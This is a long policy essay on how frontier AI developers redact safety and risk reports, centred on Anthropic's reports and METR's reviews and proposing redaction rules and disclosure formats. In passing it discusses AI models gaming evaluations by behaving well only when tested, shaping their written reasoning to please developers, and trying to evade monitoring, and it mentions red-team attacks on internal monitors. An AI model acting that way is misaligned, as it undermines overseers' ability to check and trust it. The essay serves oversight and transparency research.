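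Staff at drug regulators do a similar job for the public when they read a confidential dossier. But a drug company can't choose its regulator or decide what the regulator's report leaves out.

### What readers found in the August report

Most news coverage in August led with Anthropic raising its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) argued that the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. Filters meant to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon had not been running on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

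*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, noted that this discovery had also led Anthropic to raise an earlier risk rating. It added that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because its models had become too capable for the best tests.

These finds were useful, and they show that careful readers can learn more from a long public report than from the headlines. But Anthropic had disclosed all of this in the report. Nobody had found an error by reanalysing the company's data, as researchers did with some of the drug trials.

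In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) admits to being sceptical of these reports at first, but now thinks Anthropic reveals a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. For example, Anthropic's report covers Model 2, an unreleased model that the company has no plans to sell, although California's law requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. Mowshowitz's favourable view depends, however, on presuming that Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it", which someone with only the public version can't check.

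### What OpenAI, Google and Meta publish

All three companies, like Anthropic, publish a safety policy explaining how they intend to evaluate and reduce severe risks. OpenAI also publishes system cards that describe how it tested new models. The GPT-5 card has a section on METR's evaluation.

METR published its own account of that evaluation, with some cuts. Replying to a reader's question on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato said METR had removed details of a checklist that OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. The explanation took only a few lines and told readers what kind of material was missing.

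METR went on to assess the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and published a summary (METR, 2025). In June 2026 it did a similar evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Updates* page also lists its recommendations on OpenAI's tests of the gpt-oss models, published alongside what OpenAI did in response. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly publishes its doubts online beside the company's plan for resolving them.

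The page lists no separate review of a Google or Meta model, but it lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. A model evaluation mainly tests what the model can do, while these reviews also test whether the company's argument follows from its evidence.

Even Anthropic's reports leave a lot out. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks no company's public claims adequately cover the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that the claims companies do make are far too imprecise to verify or disprove. A company could therefore publish its whole argument unredacted and still give outsiders very little to test.

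### Four questions about each redaction

For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the differences. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluator answered four questions:

- **Scope:** what kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** did METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
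- **Balance:** did the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality:** did any of the missing text matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

The cuts were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, so readers could be confident that the rest was complete. METR agreed that the missing details were either open to misuse or commercially sensitive, and thought that publishing them would have done little for transparency or safety.

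The fourth question is the most useful to an outsider, who can't tell whether blacked-out text is a minor detail or the main support for the argument. METR found that some of the redacted text was material. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to be dangerous, and that the same assessment applied to its successor, Opus 4.1. METR's confidence in both points depended partly on redacted information about how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise this information, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shown METR.

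METR's questions also led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model trained on its written reasoning might learn to write what its developer wants to see. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. People who read only the public version would have had no reason to ask, and probably no way to get an answer.

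In its review, METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. It published the questions on its checklist but not the company's answers. It wanted to check those answers by interviewing employees separately, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account didn't differ substantially from the company's.

### From March to October 2026

In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR had received a version that included five passages redacted from the public one, and it disputed the label on one of them. The label is often all that an outsider learns about a redacted passage, so if it is wrong, readers will look for the weakness in the wrong place.

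Two months later METR reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about AI systems automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had supplied a confidential supplement with an internal review of the report, some of its measurements of how fast research was moving, and the questions from a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was a weak basis for judging the overall level of risk. METR had several objections to the survey, including its sample size and the wording of its questions. A reviewer who can see a survey's questions can criticize their wording, and publishing them would rarely give away a trade secret.

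*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examines the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies that build them. METR said it wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated at the top of the public report that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the text said so.

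Four competitors agreed to take part in this arrangement, which is an achievement, and none of them controls the conclusions. But a company can still influence how convincing those conclusions look. If METR finds that a company's agents are riskier than expected and the company refuses to release the test results that show it, METR can publish the finding, but readers will have to trust it without seeing that evidence.

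On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. The review discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and after hearing the company's comments METR made only minor changes that did not alter its conclusions.

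METR's best guess in its review was that the risk had been low, as Anthropic claimed, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples missing from the public version, which gave it a less favourable view of one of Anthropic's safeguards than the published evidence would have. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish this. But readers learned only from METR that Anthropic hadn't used its veto, and they might never have heard about a vetoed review.

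### The November assessment

In October, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company hardware and office space, and could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic also gave up its veto over publishing METR's risk analysis.

METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about 15 interviews. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

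METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

A reader can check part of this using METR's published analysis of Anthropic's version of a public index of model capabilities. That version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A sceptic can use these figures to argue that the acceleration may be modest.

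The analysis also contained scores that outsiders had not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed much. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Despite its gaps, the November assessment therefore gave the public important information it could not have worked out itself.

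METR had better evidence than the index, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was free to publish the conclusions.

| METR's publication | What companies could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the pilot report, October 2025 | Anthropic could check it for confidential information before publication | Anthropic changed nothing |
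| Four-company report, May 2026 | Each company could refuse to release its non-public evidence | METR noted in the text where missing evidence mattered |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact it | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

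Anthropic cut the most from a text that it had no general right to veto. The subject probably explains this. METR based its 20 October review solely on Anthropic's written report, but in November it drew on internal data about training, computing power and the expected performance of a future model. As reviewers get deeper access, more of what they learn will be worth hiding from competitors.

### How METR described what was missing

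METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It did so in a statement at the top of the assessment. A table further down lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in that table or at the relevant point in the text.

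This is better than blacked-out text alone, because readers can see which conclusions rest on evidence that outsiders can't examine. EMA doesn't give readers anything similar for its redactions of trial reports. However, METR warned that some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to remove.

The table can't replace the evidence, either. One of METR's main conclusions was that it had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Similarly, in the NRC's review of NuScale, the staff found the range of feedwater flow acceptable, but the reason is blanked out.

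METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This uncertainty makes the redactions a greater loss, because other experts might well interpret the evidence differently. If a result had only one sensible interpretation, readers would lose little by relying on a trustworthy reviewer's report of it.

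### Would publication speed up other developers?

Anthropic said it redacted the details because they were confidential and could help other developers move faster. PTC made a similar complaint when it called its trial report a road map for competitors. Anthropic can also argue that helping its rivals could harm the public, if faster AI development is dangerous. PTC lacked that argument, because a rival that copies a muscular dystrophy drug may give patients a second treatment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called in September for the industry to slow down.

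Outsiders can't tell how much a developer redacts for commercial reasons and how much for safety, because both are reasons to hide the same passages. A secret about training methods would be worth protecting for either reason. A measurement showing that progress is faster than the public believes might help competitors very little, but it would help legislators decide whether to act. Anthropic gave one general reason for all of its redactions, which doesn't distinguish between these cases, and EMA would have sent a justification this general back to a drug company.

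Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A finding that its models are improving twice as fast as before might please investors, even if it alarms other people. That is another reason to want to see the evidence, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

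### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The public and private versions of the August report differed on this subject. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), for example, reported that the company didn't yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

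The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

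The public sentence was true, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two. But it was misleading in a small but important way, because a reader would reasonably have imagined a figure well below two and would not have learned that Anthropic thought the true figure might already be above it. The omitted sentence contains no method that a competitor could copy. Anthropic also let METR discuss the figure in November, so it is unlikely to have been one of the company's most valuable secrets in August.

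The difference also affects how to judge the company against its own rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR found the discrepancy only because it could read both versions. Redaction marks would not have revealed it, because Anthropic could give the public a complete sentence that was more confident than the private one.

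### How independent is METR?

If the public can't see the evidence, it needs to be able to trust the people who did. Critics, including SE Gyges in September 2026, have questioned METR's independence.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations and depends on donations. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. But AI companies give it free use of their models, which METR says it uses for evaluations, research and engineering, and it needs their permission to see anything confidential. Anthropic says that an evaluator shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. METR seems more independent financially than operationally, because a company that disliked its findings could stop giving it access.

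So far METR hasn't behaved like an evaluator afraid of losing access. In May it published its finding that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than before. In November it drew attention to the redactions, and it also pointed out the difference between the two versions of the August report, which a captured evaluator probably wouldn't have done. But the evidence comes mostly from one company, Anthropic, which may be unusually willing to accept criticism.

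Mowshowitz defends the arrangement on practical grounds. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but if the report could not be had without them, "then so be it". He also suggested that the US Congress should subpoena the full version. His position seems reasonable for a single report, but as a general rule it would let companies publish less whenever they gave more access.

Cotra had set a higher standard six weeks before the November assessment. Outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, Cotra wrote, but as far as possible they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions, rather than trust the evaluator's judgement. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to tell a good evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra thought METR had come close to this standard in its earlier investigation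 of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, where a careful reader's interpretation would be "about as good as mine". Readers of the November assessment were much less able to match METR's understanding of the evidence.

Giving outsiders confidential material has risks for the company too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. But the risk of a leak grows with each additional organisation that holds a company's secrets, and Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

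### Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Byrne asked for the complete November assessment by 4 December, or else an explanation of each redaction.

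Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. The letter gives one reason for all of the redactions rather than explaining each one.

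Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

This request is harder to refuse, because Anthropic's stated objection is to information reaching other developers, and members of parliament aren't developers. The company could still argue that a committee might leak the information, or that legislatures in other countries would soon make similar requests. If so, it could let the committee read the withheld text under supervision without handing over a copy. The NRC already shows withheld text to the parties in a reactor hearing under a protective order.

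## Which redaction rules and formats would suit frontier AI?

For most arguments about whether a frontier model is safe, the best format would be the developer's own text with redactions marked, published beside a report from an outside reviewer who has read the unredacted version. The developer should give a reason for each redaction and put a harmless substitute in its place. A summary alone leaves out too much, but publishing the full text could sometimes be dangerous.

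Anthropic has already written the beginnings of a redaction rule. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) cut text that it expected to make misuse more likely, and commercial secrets whose publication would not benefit the public enough to outweigh the harm. The second ground resembles European access law, which also weighs a company's interests against the public's. But these two grounds have to cover at least six kinds of material, and the harm from publishing that material varies in kind and duration.

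### What is sensitive in an AI safety argument?

Secrecy is easiest to justify for knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. If a safety report explained how to get past a difficult step in making a pathogen, the explanation would still work decades later, and nobody could recall the published copies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests restricting such reports to evaluators with strong security. A developer can still publish how many people it tested, how it graded them and what they scored. It should be careful about naming the steps where its model helped most, because an attacker could learn from them what to use the model for.

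Publishing a way around a safeguard is dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness, and perhaps for longer, since the same method may work on another company's model. But announcing that a weakness exists is usually safe. METR disclosed in March 2026 that one of its staff had attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities. It announced similar results for OpenAI's monitoring in October. Readers learned that a skilled person could get past the monitoring within three weeks, but not how to do it.

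Publishing test questions mainly damages the test. Later models may train on the questions, so a high score could reflect memory instead of ability. A model might also learn to recognise a test of its behaviour and behave well only during the test. This harm lasts only while the test is in use, so its owner can release the questions after retiring it. Until then, the owner can publish the number of questions, the scoring rules and a few old examples. Evaluators also withhold such material. METR described its methods in an appendix to its report on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, but Cotra notes that it did not share its prompts or code.

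Details of training methods mostly help competitors, and they probably lose their value within a year or two as rivals find similar methods. Cotra's argument suggests treating methods for making models safer differently from methods for making them more capable. Companies find it very hard to share detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. Current reports rarely contain enough detail for a competitor to copy a safety technique, even though the public would benefit if it did. However, the two kinds of method overlap, since a company may use much the same training process to make a model both more capable and better behaved.

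Security details could help a thief steal a model for as long as the company keeps the same defences. The company can still publish what kind of attacker it is trying to stop and whether outside testers got in. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI commits to publishing summaries of findings from internal and independent security audits.

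Drug and nuclear regulators have no equivalent of the sixth kind, text that future models may learn from. A model trained on web pages might learn how its developer monitors it and where the monitoring fails. Anthropic described some weaknesses in its monitoring only in the private version of its August 2026 report, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Models can learn the wrong lesson from a text. Webull carried a report that a bug in Claude Mythos 5's training data had taught the model some undesirable behaviours it was only supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic had chosen that material for training, though, and a single web page would presumably have much less influence.

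Nobody knows how long this last harm would continue, because a developer can filter its own training data but not anyone else's. This ground for redaction therefore needs tight limits. Another model might learn something from almost any honest description of a model's misbehaviour, just as a terrorist might find almost any accurate description of a reactor useful. A developer could withhold the exact method a model used to try to avoid detection, and still publish that it tried, how often, and whether the monitors noticed.

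### What should the developer put in each gap?

Giving a reason for each cut takes little effort, and California already requires some justification. The reason should identify one of the six kinds of harm. OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact or summarise its disclosures "to protect intellectual property or safety", which are very different reasons. If a company labels a redacted passage "training method", readers know that the secret is mainly commercial and can ask for the passage again in two years. They can't do this if the company gives one reason for a hundred cuts.

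The developer should also mark each cut and give the length and subject of the missing text. Anthropic's updated policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, according to Webull, but a mark alone can reveal very little. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and another on the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model). A reader can guess that the missing appendix concerns security, but the title could probably have confirmed that without helping anyone steal the weights.

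Redaction marks also can't show evidence that was never in the document. When METR reviewed the same report's section on automated research, it drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Those answers were in neither the public nor the private version.

Outsiders would benefit most if the developer published a substitute for each passage it withheld. It could replace an exact figure with a range, or a dangerous test question with a harmless one of similar difficulty. The Next Web listed three things that would settle what Anthropic's August report left open, and one was an incident that Anthropic had redacted. For an incident like that, a substitute could state the type of harm, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether the company had fixed the cause.

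Text that replaces a redacted passage can also mislead, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" did, because it reads like a complete statement. Someone outside the company therefore has to check that it is worded no more confidently than the original.

The developer could also have a senior officer justify the redactions under oath, as American reactor companies do. The officer would swear that the withheld information was not already public and that nothing in it contradicted the public version. AI developers don't seem to do this yet. An oath would make one person responsible for checking, and that check might have caught some of the drug companies' attempts to redact public information. But an oath is much weaker if no agency receives it and nobody can compare it with the full text, so it should come after an outside check rather than replace one.

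### When should secrecy end, and who should decide?

Expiry dates on redactions would suit some of the six kinds of information much better than others. A developer could release test questions when it retires the test, a way around a safeguard once the fix has held for some months, and training methods after two years. Security details need a review date instead of automatic release, because old defences may still be in use. Redactions of weapons knowledge should not expire.

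The developer would probably have replaced the model by the time these passages came out, but outsiders could still use them to check whether the developer's predictions had come true and whether the reviewer had missed anything. The results would give them good grounds for trusting or distrusting the next report.

Disputes over redactions are harder to settle. METR can criticise a redaction but, unlike EMA with drug trials, can't reverse it. An outside arbiter would need the authority to order publication and enough knowledge of biology, security and AI to judge the danger. New York's new office might eventually get both. Until then, developers could agree by contract to accept a panel's decision. A company confident in its redactions would lose little by this, but it would give up control over its most valuable secrets, so few are likely to volunteer.

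A weaker version is available now. For the pilot report, Anthropic asked both its internal reviewers and METR to judge the redactions. A company that promises in advance to publish such comments unedited can still withhold a passage, but readers will know if a reviewer disagreed.

### What should reviewers and staff add?

A redaction statement takes a reviewer a few minutes to write, and METR has shown that competing developers will accept one. But the reviewer can only state whether the missing text mattered to their own conclusions, and another expert might have found something important in text the reviewer considered unimportant. The statement should therefore list the subject of every substantial cut, including those the reviewer thought harmless.

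Recorded dissent would show where informed people disagree. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger signed the internal review that Bowman and colleagues published with the pilot report. METR went further in May 2026 by publishing both its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's argument about automated research, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers could see which criticisms still applied given Anthropic's planned revisions, whereas a single final version would have hidden the negotiation.

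Staff could do more to check published reports. Anthropic made the redacted parts of the pilot report available to its technical employees generally, so many people could have noticed a misleading cut. At OpenAI, employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the safety advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Neither arrangement lets an employee who disagrees say so in the published report. Developers could include a short dissent, with the same redactions as the main text and anonymous if the writer prefers. Outside review would still be necessary, because employees may be reluctant to embarrass their employer.

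Developers should also announce when they refuse or delay a release for safety reasons. After one of its internal models was involved in a security incident in 2026, OpenAI announced that it had quarantined the model and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Members of Congress could then use that announcement as a standard for judging Anthropic. In a letter published by the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, they asked whether Anthropic would do the same.

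The notice need not include the model's name or planned release date, which competitors would like to know. It should give the type of risk, what would have to change before release, and whether the company is still using the model internally. A record of successful releases alone would mislead readers, as a record of drug approvals alone does. A developer might still fear that readers would punish it for admitting to a problem.

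### Four possible formats

A summary is the easiest format to produce and the one most people would read, but unlike a redacted report, it doesn't show where a test has been left out. OpenAI's framework nevertheless lets the company either redact or summarise, as if the two were interchangeable.

Publishing the full text with redactions marked in brackets preserves the developer's argument, including its qualifications, so critics can challenge particular steps. This format works well when the sensitive passages are short and scattered. If the developer has to remove most of the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment, readers can see the conclusions but little of the support for them.

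A reviewer's report then becomes more useful, because its author has seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic's policy now lets the company split the unredacted text among several reviewers, according to Webull. This would let a biologist review the biology and limit how much any one organisation could leak. But a mistake may lie in how the parts fit together, so at least one reviewer should read the whole argument. For example, a biologist might accept a result because the company has a filter, while a security expert accepts weaknesses in the filter because the model supposedly knows little biology.

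The fourth format is a supervised reading room, where approved experts could read the full text but not take copies. The nearest thing to this in AI is METR's own procedures, which sort information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. A reading room would extend similar access to experts who don't work for a regular evaluator.

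Keeping the text in one place would also reduce the risk of theft. In May 2026 attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had mistakenly left exposed. They failed, but METR (2026) called the attempt a near-miss. Having experts read the text in a room on the developer's premises would avoid creating another copy, though they might feel less free to criticise the company there.

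*Expanding External Access* mentions non-disclosure agreements as one way to protect hazardous information. If such an agreement covered everything an expert saw, a company could silence its best critics by giving them access. The agreement should protect specific facts and leave experts free to publish their conclusions, including that the company's argument is wrong. It should not cover anything they already knew.

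### A worked example

The company, model and study in this example are invented. A developer called Larkfield wants to release a model and claims that it gives novices little help with biological weapons. For this claim to be plausible, the model has to be fairly weak by 2026 standards. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

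Larkfield recruits 120 volunteers without training in biology and randomly divides them into two equal groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model. Each volunteer spends eight hours on five harmless planning tasks that need some of the same skills as the dangerous work. Biologists grade the answers without knowing who had the model.

The group with the model scores 34 out of 100 on average, and the other group 31. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 8 points. Larkfield had decided beforehand that a difference of 10 points would be worrying, so it concludes that the model is safe to release.

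The private file contains two complications. The group using the model scored 12 points higher on one task (task C in the public version), with an interval from 2 to 22. Larkfield also ran the study with the model's refusals switched on, so the model declined some of the volunteers' questions.

| | Summary | Bracketed full text | Reviewer's report | Reading room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Little help to novices" | A gain of under 10 points, with refusals on | Whether 10 points is a sensible limit | Larkfield's full reasoning for the limit |
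| Study design | "A controlled study" | 120 volunteers, two groups, eight hours, five unnamed tasks | Whether the tasks resemble the dangerous work | The tasks themselves |
| Result | "No significant difference" | 34 against 31 overall, and scores for tasks A to E | Whether task C matters more than the others | The skill that task C tested |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | −2 to 8 points overall, 2 to 22 on task C | Whether the study could have missed a real danger | Every volunteer's answers, for regrading |
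| Method | Nothing | General scoring rules and a harmless sample question | Any mistakes in the grading | The full scoring guide and the model's replies |

The summary is accurate, since the overall difference wasn't statistically significant, but an outsider could do almost nothing with it. With the bracketed text, a statistician could see that the overall interval stays below 10 points and that task C doesn't fit the pattern. The result for task C might be due to chance, because even if the model made no difference to any task, at least one of five independent tasks would show a significant difference about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The statistician could ask Larkfield to repeat task C with more people, without knowing what the task involved.

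Anyone could also notice that the refusals were on. That doesn't help an attacker, but it changes what the study shows, because a novice who got around the refusals might receive much more help than the volunteers did. Larkfield tested the model and its safeguards together, so it can't use the result to argue that the model lacks the knowledge.

Only someone who knows what task C involved can judge how much it matters. If most amateurs would fail at task C, a 12-point gain on it could be more dangerous than a small gain on every task. A reviewer could write that task C was "closely related to a step that normally stops novices" and that the average therefore understates the risk. This would show the public the most important weakness in the argument without revealing the step.

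The exact threshold should be public too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that its models might give relevant attackers significant help, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. Changing a threshold's wording can therefore change the result for the same evidence. If Larkfield raised its limit from 5 points to 10 after seeing the scores, readers should be able to tell.

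Larkfield would also have to state how long its claim holds. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 proposal by Marie Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sketches an argument of this kind. Its imaginary developer allows for a year of improvements in tools and prompts, and for some further training, and has to prepare a new safety case once the model improves beyond those allowances. Publishing such limits reveals nothing about biology. Without them, a company could keep citing a study of novices long after its model had improved.

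### Does it matter that no AI regulator holds the full file?

For some of these rules, it matters a great deal whether a regulator has read the whole submission, because one that has can catch a misleading substitute and rule on a disputed cut. In the EU, the AI Office can receive nearly unredacted reports, but American officials mostly depend on what companies choose to share. In Casar's letter, for example, the lawmakers had to ask again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in Anthropic's test environments before 23 July, because the company's reply had not addressed their question of 10 August.

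Buhl and colleagues suggested that, as an interim step, governments could receive the files without the power to block a release, which would let officials gain experience. They noted that outsiders might then be unable to tell whether the officials were doing their job, and proposed that regulators publish their review guidance, explain individual decisions or submit to audits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that advised the state, argued that companies could disclose sensitive commercial information to government at little risk if officials kept it secure.

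Others can apply some pressure in the meantime. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August one. Mowshowitz would ask for one next time. Academic conferences could also set conditions for the research behind these reports, as *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues for one of the largest AI conferences. None of them can demand the file as a regulator can, so the rules that need only a willing developer and an independent reviewer should come first.

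### Are models released too quickly for this?

EMA can spend 210 days assessing a medicine, but an AI developer may replace its best model within months. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. Mowshowitz said that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

Much of the work need not start from scratch each time, though. The California report noted that companies already produce much of this information for their own use. A developer can mark sensitive passages as it writes them, and reviewers can concentrate on claims that have changed since the previous model. Reviewers would also have far fewer files to handle than a drug regulator does. Buhl and colleagues pointed out that only a handful of companies build frontier models, which should make prompt and thorough review easier.

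A careful outside review will still sometimes take longer than a company wants to wait. For a model that runs on the company's own computers, the company could publish the bracketed argument at release and the reviewer's report a few weeks later. If the reviewer found a serious flaw, the company could restrict the model within hours. A company can't restrict a model this way once people have downloaded its weights, so the full review of an open-weight model should come before release.

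### What if the argument itself is the secret?

Sometimes even the outline of an argument could be sensitive. A company might rely on a hidden monitor that catches misbehaviour only because the model has no information about it. Or it might argue that a new training method makes its model safer, when its competitors most want the idea behind that method.

Companies should rarely need to redact the structure of a safety argument, because the general forms of these arguments are already public. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, for example, lists a 2025 template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. A company that fills in the template reveals its own results, but the structure of the argument was already public.

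Where the structure really is new, the company could publish the conclusion, the reviewer's confidence in it, and the kinds of evidence that would prove it wrong. Readers should trust the conclusion less than they would if they could follow the reasoning, and should ask what would happen if the secret leaked. A safeguard that works only while it stays secret may be useful, but it is a poor basis for releasing a model to millions of people, some of whom will look for its weaknesses.

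### Will developers become less candid?

Disclosure rules might lead developers to avoid testing for risks. The danger is greater than in drug regulation because AI developers have more freedom to decide what to test. METR acknowledged in a 2025 post on what companies should share about risks that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering them, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary. If Larkfield expected bad headlines about task C, it could drop the task from its next study, and redaction rules would not help because there would be no results to redact.

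METR's post proposed tiers of disclosure, in which some information goes only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. This would let a company report an awkward result without publishing every detail. It works only if the recipients can publicly correct the company when its public account is misleading, since otherwise the company could disclose a problem to them while still reassuring the public.

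A minimum list of tests, written by outsiders, would deal more directly with a developer's temptation not to look for problems. The developer would have to publish a result for each test or admit that it had not run it. The developer could still keep early drafts and internal discussions private, so that staff could raise half-formed worries without having them published. The list would need regular updates, and companies would learn to do well on the listed tests while neglecting others. Reviewers should therefore be free to add a few tests that the developer doesn't know about in advance.
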